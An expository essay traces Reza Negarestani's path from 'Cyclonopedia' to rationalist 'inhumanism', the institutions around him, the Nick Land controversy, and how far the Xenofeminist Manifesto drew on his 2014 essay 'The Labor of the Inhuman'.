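# Reza Negarestani's influence on neorationalism and xenofeminism

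## Negarestani and the publishers, schools and art institutions around him

Reza Negarestani (born 1977) is an Iranian philosopher who writes in English about reason, intelligence and what it means to be human. He holds that being human is an unfinished task, which people carry on by giving each other reasons and changing themselves in response. He also holds that general intelligence could exist in any material able to support that kind of reasoning. Since about 2014, a small group of philosophers, feminists, designers and curators has debated both ideas. Some of them call their outlook neorationalism. Others belong to Laboria Cuboniks, the collective behind xenofeminism, a feminism that treats reason and technology as means of emancipation. It is hard to establish how much Negarestani influenced either movement, partly because the people involved all seem to have known each other. They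 taught at the same online school, spoke at the same events and published with the same small presses.

### From *Cyclonopedia* to *Intelligence and Spirit*

Negarestani grew up in Shiraz during the Iran–Iraq war. In *Engineering the World, Crafting the Mind*, a long interview from shortly before his second major book came out, he told Fabio Gironi that he did badly in the entrance exam for medicine after spending his last two school years reading philosophy hidden between his science books. He ended up in systems engineering because it looked closer to philosophy. Contemporary philosophy was scarce in Iran, but when the internet arrived at the end of the 1990s, he came into contact with English-language theory circles. These included what remained of the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a 1990s group at the University of Warwick around the philosophers Nick Land and Sadie Plant that mixed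 philosophy with cyberculture and fiction.

Negarestani began *Cyclonopedia* around 2002 and spent almost three years on it; it appeared in 2008. The book is theory-fiction, meaning that it mixes argument and story without giving the reader a reliable way to separate them. It combines Middle Eastern geopolitics with Lovecraftian horror and Islamic theology. Negarestani wanted readers to doubt even that its author was real, and for a while some did. The art world received the book well. *Reza Negarestani*, a short profile from Independent Curators International, mentions its place among *Artforum*'s best books of 2009 and classes on his work at the New School, Columbia and Duke.

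Negarestani's turn to rationalism falls somewhere between 2008 and 2013. He told Gironi that he had already moved on by the time *Cyclonopedia* (2008) was in print. The first clear public sign is a gallery talk in New York, which SuckerPunch Daily announced for Saturday 20 July, a date that fits 2013. He was to discuss "a return to reason" in philosophy, politics and art with the philosopher Ray Brassier and the art theorist Suhail Malik. By early 2014 he had published *The Labor of the Inhuman*, which presents "inhumanism" as humanism carried through into constant revision of the human.

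His own explanation starts with style. He told Gironi he had learned that "not everything needs to be stylized" and that philosophy's first duty is "semantic transparency", which means readers must be able to see what a claim commits its author to. He argued that experimental prose can hide conventional thinking, and gave Land as an example. He called Land one of the greatest living writers in English, but also a political conservative whose ideas about cybernetics had not advanced since the 1970s. He recommended Rudolf Carnap and Wilfrid Sellars instead, though he granted that people may find them boring. He added that some friends and readers felt betrayed.

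Negarestani was looking back after about a decade, with a sympathetic interviewer, and his account probably makes the break look cleaner than it was. His prose changed a great deal, but he largely kept an engineer's habit of building models. He says in the interview that he wrote *Cyclonopedia* as an engineer, setting up the initial state of a system and letting it run, and that he wants philosophically informed engineers and designers to take over work he thinks political theorists do badly. *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018), his large book on mind, draws on German idealism, cognitive science and theoretical computer science.

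### The basic terms

Sentience is the ability to feel and respond to stimuli, while sapience is the ability to give and ask for reasons. A dog that runs to the door at the sound of a car is sentient. Someone who says "that can't be her, her train gets in at six" is also sapient, because another person could dispute the claim and the speaker would owe an answer. In *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part I*, Negarestani treats sentience as a biological category and sapience as a rational one, which allows for a sapient being that is not a human animal.

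Sellars, an American philosopher, coined the term "space of reasons" for the domain in which people justify and criticise claims and actions, as opposed to the domain in which one event merely causes another. The explanation that a man is carrying an umbrella because rain was forecast belongs to the space of reasons, whereas an account of the nerves and muscles in his arm does not, though both may be true.

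Inferentialism is Robert Brandom's theory that a claim's meaning lies in what it follows from and what follows from it. Anyone who says "the shop is shut" has to accept that nobody can buy milk there now, and should be able to give evidence, such as the lowered shutters. The claim is a commitment that binds the speaker to its consequences and that others may challenge. A toddler who repeats the sentence without grasping any of this has not made a claim.

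Negarestani shares neorationalism with Brassier and the British philosopher Peter Wolfendale. They see reason as a social, revisable and liberating practice that need not be tied to human biology. For example, a household may have a rule that the daughter always cooks. Once anyone may ask why, and nobody can defend the rule, it has to go, and the daughter has gained some freedom through argument. A machine that could really take part in the argument and answer for its own proposals would also be reasoning. Critics on the left tend to interpret "universal reason" as a plan to impose one order on everybody. Negarestani replied to Gironi that a universalism that ignored local needs would be "only a disguised imperialism".

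Accelerationism is a family of views that technological or social processes should be pushed further. If a warehouse were replacing its staff with robots, left accelerationists such as Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams would speed up the replacement and use it to shorten everyone's working week, as a step toward moving beyond capitalism. Land would favor the automation and the capital behind it, whatever happened to the staff. Negarestani supports Srnicek and Williams's project of building consensus, but complains that left accelerationism has no plan for education.

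### Presses, a journal and an online school

Maya B. Kronic, whom event programmes from 2014 list as Robin Mackay, founded the British press Urbanomic and its journal *Collapse*. Negarestani wrote regularly for *Collapse*, and he and Kronic edited its seventh volume, on philosophy and cooking. Urbanomic also published *Fanged Noumena* (2011), a collection of Land's writings that Kronic edited with Brassier, one of the leading neorationalists.

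In 2014 Kronic and the Berlin philosopher Armen Avanessian edited *#Accelerate*, a reader in accelerationist thought that devotes 42 pages to *The Labor of the Inhuman*. Anyone who first read the essay there would naturally take Negarestani for an accelerationist, and academic writers have done so. *Accelerationism Prometheanism Mythotechnesis*, from Goldsmiths in London, groups him and Brassier as accelerationists inspired by Land. The essay also ran in issues 52 and 53 of *e-flux journal*, whose publisher, the New York art organisation e-flux, emails exhibition announcements from around the world, so it reached artists and curators with no particular interest in accelerationism.

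The school was the New Centre for Research & Practice. Its co-founder Mohammad Salemy, a curator and artist, writes in *Can we build something out of nothing?* (2015) that the talks art venues offered were mostly one-way. He wanted graduate seminars in which teachers and students shared research, and he set them up online with Jason Adams and Tony Yanick, using consumer software. According to the New Centre, the State of Michigan licensed it on 29 August 2014. It teaches online, grants certificates but not degrees, and is funded by tuition and donations.

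The New Centre grew quickly. Its *Spring 2015 seminar season* (2014) reported nearly 200 participants in the first autumn and announced 17 seminars for the spring. Negarestani would teach "New Rationalism: The Shape of Systems to Come", Wolfendale metaphysics, and Srnicek Marx and technology. *Fall 2014 seminars and programs* (2014) already listed Lucca Fraser, later a member of the collective Laboria Cuboniks, on the board. Amy Ireland and Patricia Reed, two more members of the collective, had joined the board by December. Julieta Aranda of e-flux was on the board from the start, and in 2015 the New Centre ran a 100-day online discussion with e-flux around the Venice Biennale, publishing one new text a day.

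Negarestani stayed at the New Centre, and his publisher Urbanomic's biography, *Reza Negarestani*, lists him as director of its Critical Philosophy programme. The Centre scheduled his seminar "Enlightenment Reloaded" for early 2026, and its offerings for that year also included Wolfendale on inference and "neorationalist reason".

### The Berlin summer school of July 2014

Just before the New Centre opened, many of the same people met at a summer school at the Haus der Kulturen der Welt (HKW), a publicly funded arts centre in Berlin. The school combined seminars with two public evenings. For 2 July, HKW's *Summer School* (2014) listed Avanessian, Fraser, Deneb Kozikoski, Kronic, Negarestani, James Trafford and Wolfendale under the title "Escape Velocity: Navigating Speculative Realism". Speculative realism was a loose philosophical current of the late 2000s with which critics had associated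 Negarestani and Brassier. On 11 July Avanessian, Brassier, Anke Hennig, the designer Benedict Singleton and Wolfendale spoke on "Emancipating the Concept of Freedom". Eight of the ten speakers across the two evenings, all except Brassier and Kronic, led the seminars.

The organisers built the school around a distinction between "freedom from" and "freedom to do". Someone who leaves prison is free from the cell, but her freedom to practise as a nurse depends on training, money, a licence and other people's cooperation. The organisers complained that debates about emancipation had not yet reckoned with this difference. They then asked how one might survey "the abstract space of reason" as many concrete spaces of freedom. This link between freedom and reasoning recurs throughout neorationalism, which holds that what people can do together depends on what they can work out and justify together.

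HKW was inconsistent about who came up with the concept. In the main text for both evenings, it credited Avanessian and Negarestani. The credit line for 2 July adds Wolfendale, while the one for 11 July names Avanessian, Brassier and Wolfendale but not Negarestani. Each credit line lists only people who spoke that evening, so HKW may have matched the credits to the speakers. Negarestani certainly helped to shape the school, but the programme doesn't show that it was his alone.

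### The dispute over Nick Land

Land had a significant role at the New Centre. In spring 2015, he and Negarestani each taught one of the only two seminars marked as double-credit, and Land's was on Bitcoin and philosophy. In July 2016, both were listed for the Centre's New York residency on artificial general intelligence. By then Land was a leading author of neoreaction, a movement hostile to democracy and equality.

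A reader of e-flux Conversations' *Live blog* (2016), which covered the residency, asked whether everyone was "really just okay" with Land's appearing. Someone writing from inside the New Centre answered that people misunderstood Land, that he was "fundamentally anti fascist", and that his controversial ideas had never been part of his work there. In later posts on e-flux Conversations, a participant called "Mo" suggested that Land's flirtation with such ideas was a kind of infiltration. Even if Land meant every word, Mo argued, his work on cybernetics deserved study, as Heidegger's philosophy did despite Heidegger's politics. The two defences are hard to reconcile, since the first denies that Land held the views and the second says his work would deserve study even if he did. A poster called "hito" raised a fair question for a circle that had relied so heavily on reason, asking what the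 phrase "rational ethnonationalism", found in a text under discussion, implied "for wider ideas of rationality".

The organisers cancelled the closing session, where Land and Negarestani were due to appear together. They attributed the cancellation to "unforeseen circumstances" and did not link it to the complaints.

The pressure returned in February 2017 with a row over LD50, a small London gallery. ArtReview's *The strange case of the 'alt-right' art gallery* (2017) recounts that the gallery had hosted right-wing speakers, including Land, the previous summer. The campaign group Shut Down LD50 then targeted Land's other hosts and singled out his New Centre course. The e-flux Conversations thread *Why is Nick Land still embraced...* quotes at length the group's argument that Land's philosophy and his far-right politics are one thing, so no institution can host his philosophy without spreading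 his politics. In the replies, one poster proposed "a vow of cold silence", another thought people should read Land as "opposition research", and a third accused the campaigners of cherry-picking.

In March 2017 the Centre ended its relationship with Land. *Nick Land*, his contributor page on the Centre's publishing platform, Triple Ampersand, attributes the decision to a number of tweets from that year expressing intolerant opinions about Muslims and immigrants. This narrow reason concerns his conduct on Twitter and leaves open the campaigners' real charge, that the philosophy itself was the problem. The Centre has continued to teach and publish work about Land. It later offered an eight-session seminar, *The Trial of Nick Land*, taught by Bruno Belém, and in December 2025 its platform published Negarestani's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), which returns to his 2014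 essay in an open polemic against Land.

### What counts as evidence of influence

The people and institutions around Negarestani are closely connected, so it is easy to overstate influence among them. The strongest evidence is a stated debt or a citation. For example, Aesthetics After Finitude's *Get Reassembled by Your Own Future* (2014) announced a week of seminars at PAF, an artists' residency in France, that would build on Negarestani's work, describing them as "departing from the work of Nick Land and Reza Negarestani".

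The announcement also lists Fraser, Ireland, Singleton and Wolfendale as participants, but for these four it is evidence only of a shared event. Organisers invite people who already have something to say on the theme, and a list of names does not show who learned what from whom, or whether anyone changed their mind. Nor does a shared programme prove a shared doctrine. Land, who is not a neorationalist, appeared with Negarestani at PAF, then in a teaching season, then in a residency, and Negarestani has spent years arguing against him.

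Similar wording is even weaker evidence of influence. Negarestani calls the human "a space of navigation and intervention", and the New Centre describes its mission as "navigating the links between thought and action". One may echo the other, or both may have used a metaphor that was already common. Two people who had read Sellars would also sound alike without having read each other. Conversely, writers can adopt Negarestani's vocabulary without his arguments. Gironi raised this worry with him, asking how he would avoid followers who write "Negarestanian" word salads.

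Contact has some value as evidence because it shows that people had the chance to take up an idea, which makes a later citation easier to interpret. Reed's talk at the 2016 residency is stronger evidence than contact alone. The live-blogger for e-flux Conversations reports that she worked with Sellars's account of how scientific and everyday pictures of the world fit together, and with Negarestani's development of it. This is a listener's summary, so a citation in Reed's own writing would be better.

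## The inhuman as a task of revision

*e-flux journal* published *The Labor of the Inhuman* in two parts, in February and March 2014. Negarestani argued that people who take humanism seriously and accept all its consequences will arrive at an idea of the human they would not have recognised at the start. He does not use "inhumanism" to mean cruelty or a preference for machines, although the name can easily suggest either.

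Negarestani's prose is hard to read and he seldom states his premises in order, so a small example helps. Suppose the owners of the flats in one building form a residents' association and promise everyone who lives there an equal say in running it. They meet on Tuesday evenings and vote by a show of hands.

### From a promise to a different "we"

Negarestani starts from the view that sapience is what matters in being human. Without the ability to take part in reasoning, he writes in *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part I*, the human is "only a biological fact", and that fact creates no obligations for anybody. In the building, a resident has a say because she can object to a plan for the roof and answer objections to her own, not because of her species.

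To value humanity, then, is to take on a commitment. When the owners made their promise, they were binding themselves rather than describing the building, and their neighbours can now hold them to it.

A commitment gets its content from its consequences, as a claim does in Brandom's account, so whoever makes one has to keep asking "what else" it involves and act on the answers. Otherwise it is "as good as an empty utterance". The tenants also live in the building, and nobody tells them about the meetings. If the owners meant what they promised, they have to invite the tenants, give them votes, and then find a way to include the nurse who works on Tuesday nights. An owner who repeats the promise but refuses all of these steps hasn't really made it.

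Nobody can foresee all the consequences, because practical reasoning is non-monotonic. Reasoning is monotonic when new information can never overturn a conclusion. If every flat has a balcony, and number 12 is a flat, then number 12 has a balcony, whatever else we learn. The residents' reasoning is non-monotonic. They conclude that everyone has an equal say because anyone may speak at the meetings. That is sensible until a deaf tenant moves in. Anyone may still speak, but it no longer follows that everyone has an equal say.

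Negarestani claims more than this. He conflates non-monotonic reasoning with abduction, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's term for creative guessing at a hypothesis, and concludes that working out a commitment "will be radically revisionary" to people's expectations of who "we" are. The logic shows only that a conclusion can be overturned, and some associations may go for years without a surprise. To show that revision will happen, he needs the historical claim that people who make universal promises keep running into others they hadn't thought of. That claim is plausible, but he doesn't argue for it.

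Lastly, the concept of "human" itself has to change, with no final image to aim at. The association started as a club of owners and is now a group of residents, one of whom uses sign language and several of whom send their comments in writing. Nobody had that group in mind at the start, and it may still be incomplete. Negarestani (2014), in *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part II*, describes revision as working backwards from the future, because later consequences change what the original promise has to mean. He borrows Michel Foucault's image of man as a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea. Foucault was betting that the modern concept of man would disappear. For Negarestani the sea is reason, and each wave leaves a face with fewer fixed features, until "human" may no longer be a useful word for it.

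Negarestani (2022) later specified, in *The Inhuman (shortened version)*, that the "we" could include animals and machines. He calls being human a "transferable entitlement" that they could acquire by becoming rational agents. Whoever grants the entitlement must then respect the new agent's freedom. But the same criterion can also exclude people. A resident with advanced dementia may be unable to give or follow reasons, yet most people would think the promise covers her. Her neighbours could speak for her, but then her standing would rest on something other than sapience. Negarestani doesn't discuss people like her in either part of the essay.

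### Antihumanism, posthumanism and Land's inhuman

Antihumanists, of whom Foucault is the usual example, deny that the human has the special dignity that humanists gave it. Negarestani calls them and traditional humanists "two faces of the same coin" because he thinks both mistakenly assume that the importance of the human depends on a fixed nature. Humanists inflate that nature, antihumanists use science or technology to deflate it, and both then use it to tell people what to do. In the building, both would accept that "resident" means "owner" and wouldn't consider changing the definition. The traditionalist would defend the owners' privileges, and the antihumanist would call for closing the association.

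Posthumanism is a looser label that covers both people who expect technology to carry us beyond the human condition and people who want to stop ranking humans above other beings. Negarestani objects that both groups skip the question of what being human commits us to. In *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part I*, he says dismissively that an ethics without reasoning comes down to being good to each other, "or to vegetables for that matter". He wants to keep the human as a status that carries duties, so he presents inhumanism as an amplification of humanism.

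Land's inhuman comes from outside and destroys the people who encounter it. Triple Ampersand's *Skeletal Frameworks Against Abject Rot* (2020) traces it through two stages. In *The Thirst for Annihilation* (1992), his book on the French writer Georges Bataille, Land dwelt on rotting flesh and the dissolution of the self in death. He later gave the same destructive role to machines in runaway feedback. Le's *Spirit in the Crypt* (2019) quotes Land's forecast of "a becoming inhuman of cognition", in which capitalism drives thinking out of people and into a planetary network of machines. For the building, this would mean that a property fund buys it, software sets the rents and the residents leave. Nobody would ask the residents for their reasons, and Land would not object to any of this.

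In the polemic that Triple Ampersand published in December 2025, Negarestani's main reply is that selection is not justification. If the fund drives out every rival, that shows that it won, but somebody still has to argue that it should have. Prices can't settle the question, because they reflect coercion as well as scarcity. He also attacks Land's argument that if everything we want leads through Pythia, Land's name for a machine superintelligence, then Pythia is what we really want. Negarestani answers that a writer needs oxygen, but that doesn't make oxygen what the writer really wants.

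Le thinks Land can meet all of Negarestani's objections and that some of them attack straw men. Negarestani reads Le's defence as resting on the phrase "only time will tell", meaning that events will show which intelligence is superior, so there is no need to discuss it. Land's prediction could prove correct. But Negarestani is right that anyone who uses it to settle a dispute about value is giving a reason, and so is still taking part in the argument Land wanted to leave.

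The two conceptions of the inhuman are closer than the polemic suggests. In *Accelerationism, Prometheanism and Mythotechnesis*, O'Sullivan finds that reason in the 2014 essay shares two features with Land's technological process. Both evaluate themselves, and both act back on the present from a future they have helped to build. Negarestani now uses the word "inhuman" against Land, but O'Sullivan also points to a footnote in an earlier essay, "Drafting the Inhuman", where Negarestani acknowledged a debt to Land.

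### Why the commitment should bind anyone

Most people have never promised humanity anything, so it isn't obvious why inhumanism should bind them. Negarestani answers that if we want to remain intelligible to ourselves as humans, we ought to commit to a collective project of determining and revising what we are. A defender could add that anyone who asks "why should I?" is already asking for a reason, and has therefore accepted some of the rules of reasoning. This establishes duties such as answering objections and avoiding self-contradiction, but not a duty to join in remaking the human, since a person can answer every objection put to her without revising the definition of humanity.

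Negarestani's argument also fits awkwardly with his own criticism of humanists and antihumanists, whom he faults for arguing that because the human is such-and-such, humans ought to do X. He himself moves from the claim that humans can revise themselves to the claim that they ought to. He would reply that sapience is already a matter of responsibilities, so he has not derived a duty from a bare fact. That reply works for the responsibilities that go with making claims, but being able to revise a rule is not a reason to revise it. The residents might review their rules every year and, for good reasons, keep them. Negarestani writes of "perpetual revision", but his argument supports only a permanent willingness to revise.

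In *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part I*, Negarestani writes that reason's main objective is "to maintain and enhance itself". His argument is roughly that only a reason can show that another reason is bad, so nothing outside reasoning can correct it. He credits this point to Sellars and calls it the autonomy of reason. Because reasoning has to correct itself, it must stay in working order, and it will correct itself better as people add to its abilities. Negarestani concludes that reason serves its own growth, in contrast to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom he reads as treating reason as a means to agreement.

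The residents do have reason to look after their discussions, because if they stop taking minutes, or let the loudest owner shout the others down, they can no longer find out what is wrong with their rules. But they value good discussion for the sake of the roof, the rents and the deaf tenant. Similarly, only the rules of chess determine whether a move is legal, but it doesn't follow that the purpose of playing chess is to play more chess. People can use a self-correcting practice for a purpose outside it. Taken literally, Negarestani's formula puts people at the service of reasoning, which is where he comes closest to Land. He does describe reason's program of revision as one "over which human has no hold".

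*The philosophical disability of reason*, a critique of his later work in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, makes the related complaint that Negarestani treats philosophers' doubts about the limits of reason as mere failures of mind. If only reason may judge reason, people with such doubts will struggle to have them heard.

Negarestani has had second thoughts but has not set them out. In the preface to his summary of the essay, he mentions "some critical objections about this piece" that would need a longer post. "This piece" could mean either the summary or the original essay. Two later changes may show what bothered him. In 2014 he argued that we should maintain and broaden reason, but in the summary he replaces reason with "our autonomy". And in the 2025 polemic on Triple Ampersand he grants that a self-revising creature "can manufacture better errors as easily as better truths", so he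 wants institutions that expose every revision to counterargument, replication and appeal. He presents this as a clarification, but he is much less confident than he was in the essay that revision leads somewhere better.

### Nina Power, Fanon and Wilderson

In *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part I*, Negarestani mocks the question "Who is 'us'?" as one of the automatic replies of "kitsch Marxism", whose followers, he says, pick apart other people's norms and never produce any. He thanks Wolfendale for the term "critical reflexes" for such replies. But he dismisses the question too quickly, because the whole revision in the building starts when a tenant asks, "Who is 'everyone'?"

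In an essay for Glass Bead, a journal of art and philosophy, the British philosopher Nina Power quotes Negarestani's definition of inhumanism and agrees that reasoning tends to upset people's picture of themselves, as it did when astronomers worked out that the planets do not circle the Earth. She then turns to Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist and anticolonial writer from Martinique. In *Black Skin, White Masks* (1952), Fanon described scientists who had at last conceded that Black people were human. This was agreed in the abstract, but on certain points the white man "remained intractable", and Fanon wrote that reason's victory "made a fool of me".

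Frank Wilderson, an American writer and a leading figure in Afropessimism, goes further. He argues that Blackness is inseparable from slavery and that the humanities depend on excluding Black people. Scholars in the humanities assume that every feeling being has a story and can be redeemed. According to Wilderson, redemption makes sense only by contrast with someone who can never be redeemed. If he is right, adding Black people to the "we" can't repair it, because the "we" got its meaning from excluding them.

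Power bases her answer on Gaston Bachelard, the French philosopher of science, who held that scientists learn by destroying badly made knowledge. On this view, the racism and sexism in the history of science are obstacles for reasoning people to overcome, not part of reasoning itself. She distinguishes theoretical inhumanism, in which reasoning unsettles our self-image, from practical inhumanism, in which people treat others as less than human, and claims that the first works against the second. She quotes the xenofeminists' manifesto in support, and concludes that people excluded from intellectual and political life are "the best positioned to reinvent reason".

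This is a better answer to Fanon than to Wilderson. Fanon described people who accepted a premise and refused its consequences, and on Negarestani's account such people had never really committed themselves to it. Wilderson objects to the hope of redemption itself. In Glass Bead, Power warns against any positive analogy between slavery and science, yet she ends by looking forward to a reason that is free for everyone, which is the kind of redemptive ending Wilderson rejects. She also hands the repair of reason to the people it was used against, without saying why they should do it.

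She draws explicitly on Negarestani, quoting him near the beginning and again near the end. But she replaces Brandom's commitments with Bachelard's obstacles and adds a history of exclusion that Negarestani left out.

### Singleton on design and escape

Singleton had reached a similar conclusion eight months before Negarestani's essay, by thinking about spaceflight. *Maximum Jailbreak* (Singleton, 2013) starts from Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Moscow librarian who thought that humanity's common task was to abolish death, resurrect everyone who had ever lived and settle other worlds. Fedorov's ideas became known as cosmism. Singleton takes from them a view of the Earth as a trap, and of gravity and death as constraints that people need not accept merely because they have always been there.

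Singleton then argues that trap-making is the model for design in general. A hunter who can't outrun an animal studies its habits and sets a trap that uses them, as a snare uses the animal's struggling to kill it. A carpenter who follows the grain of the wood also works with what is already there. Escaping takes the same cunning, because the prisoner has to understand how the trap works, including how her own behaviour contributes. She learns to see herself from the hunter's side, partly as an object. Singleton borrows an example from the French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou: slaves in the French colonies called running away "stealing one's own corpse".

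Fedorov wanted to free human beings from everything except being human. Singleton thinks this limit can't hold, because people who have learned to treat themselves as part of the mechanism have no reason to stop at a sacred figure of Man. In his account, they win freedom from one constraint after another, without end. Part II of Negarestani's essay closely parallels this argument, since it also describes freedom as something people build piece by piece. Negarestani's hero is the engineer, who turns supposed natural limits into variables to adjust, and he writes repeatedly of a "cumulative escape".

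Negarestani's "we" depends on people being able to see and challenge each other's reasons, while cunning works by avoiding this. A trap works because nobody consults the animal, and a con works only while the victim is unaware of it. A residents' association that relied on cunning would break its promise, even if it got its roof mended sooner.

*Maximum Jailbreak*, Singleton's 2013 essay, cites Brassier but never mentions Negarestani. Negarestani doesn't cite the essay, but he thanks Singleton, Wolfendale, Kronic and others for suggestions or conversations in the closing note to Part II. If the idea of escape passed between them, Singleton is the likelier source, given the dates and the thanks. He had published on the subject in 2011 and was finishing a doctoral thesis on craft and craftiness, so he didn't need Negarestani to arrive at the idea. For his engineering passages, Negarestani credits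 the philosopher William Wimsatt.

Publication dates don't settle whether Negarestani or Singleton had influenced the other by June 2013, though, because Negarestani's ideas were circulating before his essay came out. Singleton's piece appeared that month in e-flux's *Accelerationist Aesthetics* issue, alongside an essay by Alex Williams. As O'Sullivan reports, Williams listed several forms that an accelerationist aesthetics might take. One was "conceptual navigation", with Negarestani as its key figure. Another was a way of acting in complex systems that Williams compared to *metis*, the ancient Greek term for cunning craft. Singleton's account of cunning relies on a well-known study of *metis* by Marcel Detienne and Jean-Pierre Vernant.

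## What xenofeminism took, changed and found elsewhere

Diann Bauer, Katrina Burch, Lucca Fraser, Helen Hester, Amy Ireland and Patricia Reed founded Laboria Cuboniks. In *New Vectors from Xenofeminism*, the group writes that the six barely knew each other when they arrived at the 2014 Berlin summer school, which they remember as Wolfendale and Negarestani's conference on rationalism. They were all feminists who liked science, mathematics and rationalist philosophy, and they were sick of hearing that interest called "unfeminine". They were also tired of the intellectual circles they enjoyed, which either overlooked them or filed their work under "feminist" or "queer".

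The collective's name began as a joke. During their two weeks in Berlin, the women kept rearranging the name Nicolas Bourbaki, the shared pseudonym of a group of twentieth-century French mathematicians, until they reached the anagram Laboria Cuboniks. They called her a "hyperstition", meaning a fiction that makes itself real. The word comes from the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, so one of the collective's earliest visible borrowings is from Land and Plant's old group.

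Hester remembers a different starting point. In *Doing Gender*, a 2018 interview in The Quietus, she calls herself "very much an outlier" at the school, where she was teaching Shulamith Firestone, the American feminist who argued in 1970 that technology could free women from the burdens of childbearing. *#Accelerate* had just come out and everyone was discussing it, and she was frustrated that accelerationists seemed unaware of almost fifty years of feminist writing on technology. After one lecture she asked what a feminist accelerationism would look like, and the future members of the collective came together over that question. Both accounts can be true, but the collective's points to the rationalism that Negarestani and Wolfendale were promoting, and Hester's to Srnicek and Williams.

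They returned home to six countries and wrote their manifesto in a shared online document, with a few Skype calls. *Appropriating the Alien* (Goh, 2019) describes the launch at Berlin's Schinkel Pavillon in late May 2015, where members took turns reading the manifesto aloud. By 2019 it was available in twelve languages.

### The argument of the manifesto

The Xenofeminist Manifesto, which Glass Bead later reprinted, has 27 short sections numbered in hexadecimal, the base-16 notation that programmers use. The headings that group them, such as "Interrupt", "Parity" and "Overflow", are names of processor status flags. The manifesto names no thinkers, which makes its sources harder to trace.

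The collective agrees with earlier feminists that men have dominated philosophy and science. But in its view, a feminist who concludes that reason is patriarchal "by nature" concedes defeat, because she treats men's control of reason as permanent. If a physics department has only ever hired men, feminists should change its hiring and keep the physics. The collective writes that "Science is not an expression but a suspension of gender". Whether an equation holds doesn't depend on the sex of the person who wrote it down, so a science that men control is failing by its own standard.

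Alienation usually means something bad, as when Marx used the word for workers whose products belong to somebody else and confront them as a hostile power. The collective uses it mainly for distance from whatever seems natural or immediate, and claims that freedom requires more of it. A girl whose family has always told her that women exist to look after others can't question that idea or choose differently until she sees her own upbringing a little as a stranger would, which is uncomfortable.

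The collective also calls xenofeminism "gender-abolitionist". It wants a society in which the traits people now sort into masculine and feminine no longer decide who has power, not one in which everybody is the same. It likewise wants skin colour to matter no more than eye colour. Hester told The Quietus that if there were enough ways of doing gender, nobody would find it useful for sorting people.

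The manifesto, which ends with the line "If nature is unjust, change nature!", makes two claims about nature that look contradictory. The collective is anti-naturalist about morality, since being natural never shows that something is right. It is also thoroughly naturalist about what exists, because it thinks nothing is supernatural, so scientists can study everything and technology can in principle alter it. Death in childbirth, for example, is natural and used to be common. Hardly anyone thinks this is a reason to put up with it, and because its causes are physical, doctors have learned to prevent most of it.

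The collective also applies this argument to its allies. Gay and trans people often defend themselves by saying they were born this way. The collective calls that "a defensive concession at best", since it accepts nature as the standard.

aly (2020), in *Xenofeminism*, thinks the manifesto's two claims about nature pull apart, and traces them to different ancestors. Donna Haraway, the American theorist of the "Cyborg Manifesto" (1985), held that humans are already hybrids of organism and machine, so there is no purer nature to return to and none to escape. Firestone wanted technology to carry humanity beyond nature. If nature is all there is, aly asks, how can anyone change it? This is less damaging than it looks. An engineer who dams a river is part of nature, and so is the concrete, but the river still changes course. As a guide to the manifesto's sources, though, aly is persuasive, and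 neither ancestor is Negarestani.

### Comparing it with *The Labor of the Inhuman*

Negarestani published his essay a few months before the summer school, so the collective could easily have read it. He doesn't discuss gender, but several passages resemble the manifesto.

The closest parallel concerns description (how things are) and prescription (what people should do). In *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part I*, Negarestani writes that description without prescription is "the germ of resignation", while prescription without description is "whim". The collective urges "constructive oscillation between description and prescription". Two sections later it attacks two political moods that fit Negarestani's two failures well. Melancholy, the left's habit of mourning its defeats, ends in lassitude, and illusion, the belief that the weak can win without a strategy, ends in wishful thinking. The similarity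 goes beyond wording, because the same two failures follow from the same two omissions, but the collective does not cite him here. Goh finds the complaint about left-wing melancholy in Srnicek and Williams's accelerationist manifesto of 2013, which Negarestani praises in Part II of his essay. The collective may have taken the complaint from them and the framing from him.

The refusal of the given is weaker evidence of Negarestani's influence. The collective writes that people should accept nothing as "fixed, permanent, or 'given'", and Negarestani writes that humanity is "not simply a given fact". But the manifesto also uses Sellars's phrase "myth of the given". Sellars was attacking the idea that raw experience can support our beliefs without needing any support itself. For example, a shop assistant who sees that a tie is green must already know what counts as green and in what light to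 judge it. Brassier, Wolfendale and Negarestani all draw on Sellars, and any of them could have passed the phrase on. Firestone had reached the political conclusion long before. In a passage that aly quotes, she wrote that nobody could still justify a sex class system "on grounds of its origins in nature".

Negarestani calls "we" a project whose boundaries are "constructible and synthetic". Hester told The Quietus something very similar, that the universal is "synthetic", a "we" that people build together, but that was three years after the manifesto appeared. The manifesto only mentions in passing how architecture affects the ways "a 'we' can be articulated". Its universal is "generic", a word Negarestani also uses for the human subject. Goh suspects that the source is the French philosopher Alain Badiou, since Badiou built on Bourbaki's mathematics.

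The two accounts of "we" also differ in substance. Negarestani made fun of people who ask who "us" is, but the collective insists on asking, because people so often treat what is male as sexless and what is white as raceless. It wants a universal "built from the bottom up" by people whom earlier universals left out.

Negarestani and the collective both describe freedom as work. Negarestani writes that liberation is "a project, not an idea or a commodity", and the collective calls alienation "the labour of freedom's construction". The summer school is the most likely link between them here. Its organisers had built the programme around the difference between freedom from and freedom to, and the collective asks in the manifesto for "freedom-to rather than simply freedom-from". The six women spent nearly two weeks at an event on this topic, which is better evidence of a link than similar wording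 alone. However, it doesn't show how much came from Negarestani rather than his co-organisers.

Some minor terms also overlap, including navigation, platform, hegemony, bootstrapping and open source. Most of these were common among programmers, and the collective compares its approach to that of programmers who use Lisp and Scheme.

The manifesto's main theme, alienation, has no real counterpart in Negarestani's essay. A nearer match is "Cyberpositive", a 1994 essay by Plant and Land. Goh quotes their line "We are all foreigners now, no longer alienated but alien". The collective writes, "We are all alienated – but have we ever been otherwise?" It then uses the idea to argue for abolishing class, race and gender as systems of power, which Land would reject. An obvious model for the manifesto's tone is the cyberfeminist manifesto that the Australian art group VNS Matrix wrote in 1991. The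 collective wrote "timidly" to VNS Matrix in 2014 to invite them to a seminar, and the two groups have worked together since.

### Hormones, homes and situated reason

Negarestani wrote about revising norms in general, while the collective chose particular norms to revise. One was the long-standing power of clinics to decide which trans people could have hormones. Online black-market pharmacies and freely available medical knowledge weakened that power, but the manifesto doesn't count this as a victory, since patients had only exchanged control by bureaucrats for control by the market. The collective asks whether people could build "free and open source medicine" on the model of free software.

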